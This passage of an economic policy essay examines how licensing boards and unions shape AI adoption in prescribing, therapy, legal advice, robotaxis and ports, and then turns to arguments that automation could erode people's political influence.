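Utah's experiment with AI prescribing has grown since the dispute over Doctronic began. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, decided to sign on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, neither August AI's refill service, one of the four, nor another new pilot, for pelvic floor therapy, had started by early October. Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a doctor checks every renewal. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months from signing, so it ends in January 2027 unless the state extends it.

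Federal regulators could still intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the acne system might be a medical device that needs FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

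Doctors worry that the system will miss a change in a patient's health or an interaction with a new drug. So far there is little evidence either that it is safe or that it is harmful. Doctronic gave the state its own analyses of cases where its system and its doctors disagreed, and none of the reported cases carried more than "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published rating scale. An outside team hired to attack the system found potential weaknesses, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

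Utah's review requirement is at least designed to match the level of risk. Doctronic may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment plan, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The checks ease only if the system proves safe. The state also considered whether to make access to a patient's health record a condition of the pilot, and compared the risks in emergency, urgent and chronic care (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

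The stages may still be too short. Nolla Health's acne pilot drops advance approval after 100 patients. Even if none of those 100 prescriptions contained a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After another 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, since the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe cases and the system can choose only from approved treatments, but it would offer little reassurance about blood thinners. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations, but patients can learn little from that figure about how harmful the other 4 per cent would have been.

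Doctors' financial interest is less clear than their critics suggest. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and some of its patients would otherwise have paid to see a dermatologist. But a doctor who renews a prescription between appointments may not bill for it. In the model, unpaid work has a negative margin, so doctors should be glad to lose it. Their financial interest lies mainly in renewals that would have required a paid visit, and in what AI may do next. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone that he wants AI to order tests and analyse results too, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients.

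Health systems may view AI differently from individual doctors because they can keep the savings from it. Their interest in Utah's pilots fits the version of the model in which the organisation and the professional have different interests, though they may also think the pilots are safe. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which would not lose review work to AI, backed the licensing board's call for a suspension in May. Its support makes it harder to attribute all the opposition to concern about income.

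The licensing board's position is also harder to test than Utah's. If every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, as the board wrote, it isn't obvious what pilot result could justify skipping it. The board may have softened in practice, since it now has a joint working group with the state, and Nolla worked with it before launching.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken mixed positions on AI. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA says that AI cannot be. In August 2026 it published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to care, as Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. In October it set out how AI could gain authority through evidence, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. The October approach can adjust to the risk AI poses, provided that somebody decides in advance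 how much evidence is enough, whereas a ban on licensing AI applies however safe the AI becomes.

### Therapy

Several states have also restricted AI in mental health care. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and, with safeguards, to support their practice, but the software may not conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. This is almost exactly the line one would expect from the model, because therapists who are paid by the session keep that income while AI helps with their paperwork.

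Safety is also a serious reason to draw the same line. A chatbot may miss a sign that someone is suicidal or agree with a delusion, and a person in crisis is poorly equipped to notice. Some evidence suggests that a carefully built system can help. In a Dartmouth trial of about 200 adults published in 2025, people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial is stronger evidence for supervised AI therapy than for unsupervised AI therapy.

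The Illinois law fits the risk imperfectly. It exempts peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a distressed person can still confide in a general chatbot that was not designed or tested for this. Yet the law bars even a specialised system with good trial results from presenting itself as a therapist. A rule based on risk would depend on how a system responds to someone in danger, whatever its maker calls it. The present rule mainly protects the public from services that falsely claim to be therapy, and also protects therapists from competition by services that could make that claim truthfully.

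### Legal help

Many people who could use a lawyer do without one. In The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Public Access to Essential Professional Services*, the economist Clifford Winston, a critic of licensing, writes that lawyers do not serve roughly 80 per cent of the American public, and that free work for the poor makes up at most 2 per cent of legal representation. The 80 per cent figure overstates the problem, because not everyone without a lawyer needs one. But Winston puts the minimum cost of legal help at $300 for a simple contract, $1,500 for a simple bankruptcy and $10,000 for an employment dispute, and someone facing bankruptcy might not have $1,500 for a lawyer.

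Every state restricts legal practice to people with a licence. Drafting a contract for someone else has long counted as legal practice, so an unlicensed person who did it for money could expect to be ordered to stop. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who studies licensing boards, told Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that such rules are hard to apply to a chatbot. It isn't clear whether the user who asked for the contract or the company that built the chatbot would be breaking them. She expects that lawyers will resist at first and that much of this work will then stop counting as legal practice.

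Allensworth thinks lawyers worry about both bad advice and lost income. The worry about bad advice is well founded. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot can lose their home, and may not discover the mistake until it is too late to appeal. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Those lawyers were licensed and had signed the brief, so their signatures did not guarantee that anyone had checked it.

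*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, makes a better case for professional rules than most lawyers' groups need to make to defend their own monopoly. Clients can't easily judge advice, so the law requires professionals to be competent and loyal, and lets clients sue when they are not. The article argues that people who take advice from AI need the same protection. If a professional who understands the technology supervises the AI, that professional's licence may be enough. An unsupervised AI should need its own licence before it gives advice. Professional discipline is less useful, because the threat of punishment won't make software more careful.

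This would keep the duty to give good advice without reserving the work for lawyers. Under an unauthorised-practice rule, by contrast, the first test is usually who gave the advice, and its quality comes second. A correct answer from software to a simple question about a lease may count as an offence, while a licensed lawyer who gives a worse answer risks only the usual complaint or lawsuit. Allensworth's example of overreach comes from outside law. Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursued a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals. She reports him saying that this effectively shut down his business, because getting a licence would have taken months.

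Lawyers' financial interests also differ from those of radiologists. A lawyer who charges a flat $300 for a contract gains when AI drafts it in minutes, but one who bills by the hour may lose money even from AI that only assists, unless it brings in more clients. A chatbot that helps someone who could never have paid a bankruptcy lawyer's $1,500 fee doesn't reduce that lawyer's income. If unauthorised-practice rules were mainly about income, lawyers should care most about software that serves paying clients. Rules meant mainly to prevent harm should be strictest where a mistake is serious and hard to reverse, as in an eviction or a deportation. In practice a blanket ban covers both situations, and it does the most harm to people who have no lawyer to fall back on.

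Utah and Arizona have tried looser rules for legal services. Since 2020 Utah has let approved companies offer these services in new ways, in some cases through software or people without a law licence, while a regulator watches for harm. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021. Researchers at Stanford Law School who studied both programmes in 2022 found little evidence of harm to consumers. This is encouraging, but complaints are a weak measure of bad legal advice, since clients often can't recognise it. Having independent lawyers review a sample of files would be a better test.

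The two reforms also affect access differently. Arizona's mainly changes who can invest in a law firm and share its profits, which may make legal services cheaper but leaves lawyers giving most of the advice. Utah's changes who, or what, may give advice. For someone who would otherwise face a court alone, the advice Utah's reform allows should be compared with no help at all. Neither a low complaint count nor a lawyer's warning about errors shows how much better or worse off that person would be with the advice.

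## What union resistance delays: driverless vehicles and automated ports

A union can't deny anyone a licence, so it has to slow a technology through employers, legislators or courts. It can negotiate a clause in a collective agreement that stops an employer from introducing certain machines, or makes it settle staffing with the union first. An employer that refuses such a clause risks a strike. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts for three days in a dispute over pay and automation. Fortune (2024) compared their fight with the one over push-button elevators, which elevator operators and nervous passengers resisted for about 50 years. In 1945, a strike by the operators shut down New York City.

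A union contract doesn't bind a robotaxi company that employs no union members, so unions also seek laws that require a human operator in every vehicle. Such a law removes most of the financial reason to automate, because the company has to pay for both the software and a driver.

Unions need politicians to pass laws, and the Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, seek allies in both parties. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that the union's convention warmly received Hawley and two Democrats, Cory Booker and Ro Khanna, and that its president, Sean O'Brien, has grown closer to President Trump. Unions can also withhold campaign help. According to Greenhut, in *California’s AI Fight Has National Implications*, the state's labour federation warned Governor Gavin Newsom that its members would have little reason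 to campaign for him if he ignored what was taking away their jobs.

### Suderman's charge and the unions' reasons

The journalist Peter Suderman accused unions of protectionism in *Labor Unions Hate Robots*, a July 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that they almost always value their members' jobs above "technologies that save time, money, and lives". His argument is mainly about the Democratic Party, in which one faction promises abundance through markets and building, and another promises affordability through public programmes. Both think ordinary life costs too much, but the party depends on unions, so neither is well placed to confront them when they block something that would make life cheaper.

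The unions give safety and self-government as their reasons for resisting. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey (2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*) that people are entitled to decide how society develops and uses this technology. He also said that robotaxis are designed to get rid of the driver at the expense of public safety. Governing reported that in Boston, Steven South of Teamsters Local 25 accused Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, of "steamrolling into cities" without concern for the people who live and work there. Prof G Media's *The War on Waymo* points out that the union also has a stake of its own, because it would lose dues and political influence if automation reduced its membership.

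Suderman's "almost always" goes too far. Unions of electricians and plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building data centres, which give their members work. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that many unions will support a technology that comes with training and doesn't replace jobs. The pattern is much the same in the professions, where people welcome AI that assists them but not AI that replaces them. The charge is most plausible for technologies like driverless vehicles, which replace the driver entirely.

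### What the Teamsters have sought

The Teamsters' main demand is a "safety operator" on board every robotaxi and autonomous truck. In Boston, Local 25 backed a proposed city ordinance that Waymo said would effectively ban its service, according to Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025). Massachusetts' permit process already requires a human behind the wheel. One bill in the state legislature would lift that requirement, and a rival bill supported by the Teamsters would write it into law. *The War on Waymo* describes the contest as unresolved.

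California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. The state then wrote rules under which companies can apply to test and deploy heavy trucks with no driver, and the Teamsters sued on 5 August 2026. Reports differ on how many jobs the union thinks the rules threaten. CarScoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000, while Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) gives about 400,000. Despite the suit, the state issued its first test permits in August to truck companies including Aurora and Kodiak, according to Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026).

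Washington, DC, is considering a different compromise. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill of 9 November that would allow up to 200 robotaxis per company and give ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively. The cap would limit the benefit to passengers, but the bill would strengthen drivers' position without requiring a driver in every car.

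### How safe the cars are

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. The company counts every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault, using reports that federal regulators require.

Waymo bases the human figure on crashes that police recorded in the same counties, excluding those on freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It then raises the figure to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent.

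The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, checked the comparison by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of individual crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81 per cent fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. Because Waymo had only 14 such crashes, the true reduction could be from 68 to 89 per cent. The researchers also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

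Both comparisons are with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show that Waymo drives better than a careful professional. They also don't cover other companies. Waymo's former rival Cruise closed its robotaxi programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Teoh and colleagues note that other companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive. The Teamsters' safety warning is therefore weak against Waymo on city streets, but harder to dismiss for companies that don't release this data.

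The record on freeways is worse. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break. Similar intrusions in May had led to restrictions and corrective action, which evidently did not work. Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101 (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

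Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets and filed two recalls. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on a remedy for the first, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

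None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure, which covers only surface streets. But it does mean nobody should apply that figure to freeways, where a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people. Heavy trucks would do most of their driving on freeways, so Waymo's record offers little support for removing their drivers.

### Injuries avoided per 100 million miles

If robotaxis drive 100 million miles on city streets in place of average human drivers, and both crash rates stay as measured, they will avoid many injury crashes. At the insurance institute's rates, human drivers would have 149 injury crashes over that distance and robotaxis would have 28, a difference of 121. At Waymo's rates, the totals would be 377 and 67, a difference of 310, and about 20 of the avoided crashes would have caused a serious injury or a death. These are counts of crashes, and a single crash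 may injure several people.

The two sources agree on the percentage but disagree about how dangerous human driving is. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo's figure better reflects the streets its cars use, but it depends on more adjustments.

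The results slightly overstate the robotaxis' safety because nobody was in the car to be hurt in nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes that the institute studied. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the others did, and if every crash with unknown injuries is counted as an injury crash for both groups, the reduction would be about 66 per cent and the robotaxis would avoid about 111 crashes.

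The assumption that each robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one matters much more. Robotaxis drive some distance empty between passengers, and some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. In a 2017 survey of seven American cities, Regina Clewlow and Gouri Mishra of the University of California, Davis, found that 49 to 61 per cent of ride-hailing trips would otherwise have been made on foot, by bicycle or by transit, or not made at all. The table assumes that robotaxis drive 40 per cent of their miles empty, except in the first row, where a human ride-hailing driver would have driven just as many empty miles. It also assumes that buses keep running with or without these passengers.

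| What 100 million robotaxi miles replace | Human-driven miles removed | Change in injury crashes, institute's rates | Change in injury crashes, Waymo's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ride-hailing | 100 million | −121 | −310 |
| Trips in private cars | 60 million | −61 | −159 |
| Half private cars, half transit, walking or no trip | 30 million | −17 | −46 |
| Only transit, walking or no trip | 0 | +28 | +67 |

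So the same fleet could prevent hundreds of injury crashes or cause dozens. Injuries rise if more than about 82 per cent of the robotaxis' own miles are additional, however small the fleet is compared with all traffic. Waymo argues that injuries would rise only if robotaxis increased overall traffic by more than 80 per cent, which it considers unrealistic, but that condition is wrong and much harder to meet. Exceeding 82 per cent of the robotaxis' own miles is still unlikely where they mostly compete with human ride-hailing, but a city with good transit should expect a smaller benefit than the headline figure. New trips also have some value, for example to a blind person who could not easily travel before, so a few more crashes would not by themselves show that the service was harmful.

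### What a safety operator would buy

The same figures can help assess whether a safety operator is worth requiring on city streets. If an operator costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, the operator adds $2 a mile, or $200 million per 100 million miles. If the operator prevented every injury crash that robotaxis still have, the requirement would cost between $3 million and $7 million per crash prevented.

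Operators could prevent far fewer crashes than that, because other drivers cause most of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64. If operators prevented only that share, the cost would be between $19 million and $46 million per injury crash prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $14 million. Operators would also cause some crashes by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment.

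On city streets, the rule would make the service too expensive to run and add very little safety, at least for a company with Waymo's record. The case for an operator is stronger on freeways, where there is no comparable safety record and where a person in the driver's seat could probably have kept the three cars out of the construction zone. A temporary requirement for heavy trucks, ending after a stated amount of safe driving, could be justified in the same way. But drivers' own safety is a reason against such a requirement. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, defends driverless trucks partly by arguing that trucking is dangerous and damages drivers' health.

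### Automated ports

On the docks, the union's restriction on automation is already in force. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) has a contract with East and Gulf Coast employers until September 2030 that keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers largely by themselves, but they must first agree staffing with the union, and new cranes of this type come with guaranteed jobs for dockworkers. Donald Trump publicly supported the union's position on automation in December 2024, a few weeks before the union and employers reached their deal.

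City Journal, a conservative magazine, writes that Rotterdam, Shanghai and Singapore have adopted smart cranes and self-driving transporters, while East Coast ports have lagged behind even Los Angeles and Long Beach. *Robots On the Loading Dock*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that automation lets a port move more containers per hour.

Broader studies are less encouraging. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed the industry in 2018 and found that automated terminals cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent, but productivity fell by 7 to 15 per cent when operators had expected it to rise. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal needed operating costs about 25 per cent below those of a conventional one to offset the cost of its equipment and its lower productivity, so only some would recover their investment. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental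 body linked to the OECD, concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation, with mixed effects.

These averages include early projects that went badly, and Shanghai's results may show what a well-run terminal can achieve. Automation also saves more where wages are high, as they are on American docks. Still, the evidence doesn't support attributing the gap between Shanghai and New York to a union contract.

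West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which in 2008 accepted employers' right to automate in return for protections for its members. More than 15 years later, employers had automated only a few of the dozen or so container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The union still fought individual projects, and *Workers at America's busiest ports are fighting the robots* (Michigan Public, 2022) describes one of those fights. But if automation had been clearly profitable, employers would probably have automated more terminals.

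Any savings would also be small for each shopper. Suppose a terminal spends $200 on handling a container and automation cuts that by a quarter, before the cost of the equipment. If the container holds goods worth $50,000 and the terminal passes on the whole saving, prices fall by 0.1 per cent. Over millions of containers the savings would be substantial and could justify automation, but they would do little to lower the cost of living, which is Suderman's concern.

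### How much of the delay is due to unions

A union is responsible for a delay only if the technology would have arrived sooner without its opposition. *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shows how easily a critic can overlook this condition. It notes that two federal bills to speed up autonomous vehicles failed after 2017 and that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, though it concedes that opponents of the bills were not to blame for all of those deaths.

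Union opposition to the bills was to blame for hardly any fatal crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about one fatal crash over the 50 million driverless miles the company had logged by the end of 2024. If the bills had let Waymo drive ten times as far, and its cars had avoided every fatal crash, the extra driving would have prevented about ten. Driverless cars were held back in those years mostly because companies were still learning to build them. Safety advocates, trial lawyers and insurers also opposed the bills.

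Driverless vehicles face delays even in Texas, where unions have little say. Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another that drove into floodwater. Federal vehicle standards, which assume a human driver, also slow deployment. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car only in July 2026, according to Reason.

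California's freeway ban also came from a regulator responding to a technical failure. The state's own rules kept driverless heavy trucks off its roads until 2026, the governor vetoed the bills the Teamsters wanted, and testing began despite the union's lawsuit. The union may have made officials more cautious, but no one has measured by how much.

Boston is a stronger case for the critics. Waymo wants to operate there, and the Teamsters are prominent opponents, but the opposition extends beyond the union. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* describes near-unanimous hostility at a city hearing, and Prof G Media reports that the share of Americans who think autonomous vehicles make roads safer has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2018. Boston also has snowy winters, and Waymo's safety record comes from cities with almost no snow.

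Suppose a Boston fleet would drive 20 million miles a year, slightly less than Waymo's total in Austin so far. If those miles replaced human ride-hailing, each year of delay would lead to 24 to 62 more injury crashes. If half the passengers would otherwise have taken transit, walked or stayed at home, and the rest would have used their own cars, the increase would be 3 to 9. If there was an even chance that the state would have allowed the cars without the union's opposition, the union's expected share is half of those figures.

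The ILA contract clearly prevents full automation at the ports, so unions are responsible for whatever is lost by that. It is uncertain whether employers would have automated much without the contract, and experience on the West Coast suggests that many would not. The benefit of robotaxis on city streets is well established, but unions have so far caused little of the delay in introducing them. That could change quickly. Understanding AI warns that driverless cars may become common in Republican states while Democratic ones ban or heavily restrict them. If a dozen large cities each kept out a fleet driving 100 million miles a year at the Teamsters' request, there would be about 1,450 additional injury crashes a year at the institute's rates if the cars would have replaced human ride-hailing, or about 200 under the mixed assumption used for Boston.

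## Why being needed for work may give people political influence

The delays counted so far hurt people as patients, passengers and customers. The main argument that the same people could lose something else, their influence, as AI takes over work comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their subject is the long-term position of humanity rather than any particular job. The argument has six steps:

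1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. The rest comes from dependence, because these systems can't run without human work, taxes, spending and cooperation.
3. AI offers employers and governments a substitute for people. Competition pushes them to use it, and those that hold back lose ground to those that don't.
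4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Deliberate choices such as boycotts lose force too.
5. Losses in one area deepen losses in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping laws and opinion, which lets them replace more.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change what happens, and they have no way to win their position back.

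The argument depends most on the claim that being needed for work gives people political influence, and that claim is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues admit that people easily overlook this effect because every society so far has needed people's work.

The fifth step also counts against the most obvious remedy, which is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would rely on the state for their living when it no longer depended on their taxes. Paying people may still be the best option, but it would work only as long as voters could keep the payments coming.

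Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument from economics. He expects that a country's output, innovation and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. The rich and powerful would then have reason to undo public education and little reason to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

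### What institutions need from people

Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes out of people's pay. A government that depends on taxing wages has reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and employed. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence helped push states towards public schooling and wider political rights. If AI companies came to produce most of the country's income, the government could tax them instead, and would have to keep a few firms content rather than millions of workers. Workers' leverage is indirect, though, because employers deduct income tax before paying them, so few people could threaten to withhold it.

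Strikes are workers' most direct form of leverage. Suppose a strike costs an employer $10 million a day and meeting the workers' demand would cost $50 million. After five days, the strike has cost as much as giving in would have. If AI can keep 80 per cent of the business running, the strike costs $2 million a day, and the workers have to hold out for 25 days to reach the same point. But automation can increase the leverage of the workers who remain. Twenty technicians who keep an automated port running could close it more easily than thousands of dockworkers can, and they might use that power for their own benefit rather than the public's.

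Officials and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. One refusal is often not enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, so the army replaced him and other commanders carried out the order. A ruler therefore needs enough people to obey, and can't treat soldiers, or the population they come from, too badly. Police and military forces made up largely of machines would remove most of that constraint. A developer could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controlled their design could remove that feature.

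Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Businesses mostly make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money. Suppose national income grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while workers' share falls from 60 per cent to 10. Their income rises from 60 to 100, making them two-thirds richer, but they now direct a tenth of the economy instead of three-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is when people can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

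Spending probably gives people less political influence than the other channels, because a government can ignore what shoppers want even if shops keep supplying it. The power to refuse orders matters most in an emergency, because it can still work when elections have failed.

### When the wage share collapses

How much people are still needed for work depends on how fast AI takes over tasks and whether it leaves any for them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an economic model of this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task humans can. In the model, work consists of many small tasks of differing complexity, and doing more of one task is of little use without doing more of the others. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

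Capital spreads over the automated tasks and workers over the rest. As long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour, workers are the bottleneck and earn more than the machines that could replace them. They lose that advantage once the automated share of tasks, Φ, reaches

Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before the 91 per cent mark. Rising pay early on is therefore a poor guide to what comes later.

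Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with about 66 per cent of income going to labour:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages roughly keep up.
- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise a little, then collapse before machines take the last tasks. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, nearly all of it going to the owners of capital.
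- **Full automation in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation, then slow progress.** Wages collapse at first. Capital then builds up until workers are scarce again, and wages start to recover around the ninth year.

The argument about influence concerns labour's share of income more than the level of wages, and one can rise while the other falls. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters to an economy where some tasks always remain for people to do and people save a constant share of their income.

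| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

At 12 per cent growth a year, wages double about every six years, but output grows by 18 per cent a year, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The paper has the share going to one in this case, but wages growing more slowly than output implies zero.) A government could therefore need its workers' taxes less every year even while their pay rose faster than ever before.

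Workers would not lose the power to strike just because wages had fallen to a tiny share of income. Wages reflect what one more worker adds, while the power of a general strike depends on what would happen if everyone stopped working. In this model, as long as some tasks require workers, output falls to zero without them. Only full automation removes the power to strike, although workers would have to be well organised to use it.

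Other assumptions can make the outcome for wages better or worse. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages can stagnate even when automation is slow. In a simulation where such an input receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years. Faster scientific progress could raise wages again after a collapse. Reserving some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, could do the same but would reduce output somewhat.

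*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages keep rising and labour keeps most of its share of income. But AI has kept advancing quickly so far, which gives little reason to count on an interruption.

### What people learn at work

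Work may also teach people enough to judge what their government is doing. Adam Smith worried that a worker confined to a few simple operations would become unable to judge his country's interests. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) turns this worry into a model of work and elections.

Each worker in the model has a fixed amount of knowledge to divide among several fields. At a port, a customs specialist knows about inspections and a terminal operator knows about loading ships. A coordinator knows less about each field but understands how inspections, berths and railways fit together. Firms employ few coordinators because work that draws on several fields takes longer.

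People then use what they know to judge policies. A voter's understanding of a policy is

(1/ℓ) × min(s/u)

where s is the share of the voter's knowledge in a given field, u is the share of that field in the knowledge the policy calls for, and ℓ is a number that rises with how many fields the policy involves. Taking the minimum across fields means that a single gap spoils the whole. A customs specialist who knows nothing about railways can't judge a port expansion at all, however much he or she knows about inspections.

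Voters who understand a policy better are more likely to notice when a candidate improves it, so improving it wins more votes. Candidates therefore put in more effort as voters' average understanding rises. Employers pay for knowledge that helps production, but nobody pays for its effect on elections, so the market can leave people too specialised.

AI's effect on this depends on whose work it takes over. In one of Bonomi's examples, 48 of 100 workers specialise in one of three fields, 36 coordinate two and 16 understand all three. Suppose AI replaces 8 per cent of human labour and the displaced workers move into the remaining jobs. Output rises by about 9 per cent whichever jobs AI takes, but the number of workers who understand all three fields rises to about 17 if AI replaces specialists and falls to about 9 if it replaces those who understand all three.

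If every policy also involves all three fields, and its quality rises with the square root of voters' average understanding, public services improve by 13 per cent in the first case. In the second, they get 20 per cent worse, although the government has more money to spend. Firms have no reason to consider this effect on public services, and Bonomi proves that they may automate coordination for a very small saving even when society would be better off if they automated specialist work.

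The evidence linking work to political knowledge is modest. In a Dutch survey, people answered questions about family policy more accurately when the subject was closer to what they knew from their jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point higher share of correct answers, where the average was 49 per cent. In a European Central Bank survey, people who supervised a team were 2.6 points more accurate on questions about inflation and the bank's role, as were people who contributed to strategy. The difference fell to 1.3 points when Bonomi compared the same people in different years.

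Bonomi does not claim that the jobs caused the knowledge, and neither survey tests whether that knowledge makes politicians behave better. AI could also explain a port expansion to voters who have never worked near a port, and this might easily outweigh effects this small. In the model, every displaced worker finds a new job, so it describes a partly automated economy rather than the end state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It still suggests that people's influence may depend on which work people still do, as well as how much.

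### Evidence from unions

Many American states have right-to-work laws, which let employees covered by a union contract refuse to pay the union. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) uses these laws to study how weaker unions affect politics. It compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border from 1980 to 2016, before and after one of the states passed such a law. The counties had similar economies and had voted alike before the law passed.

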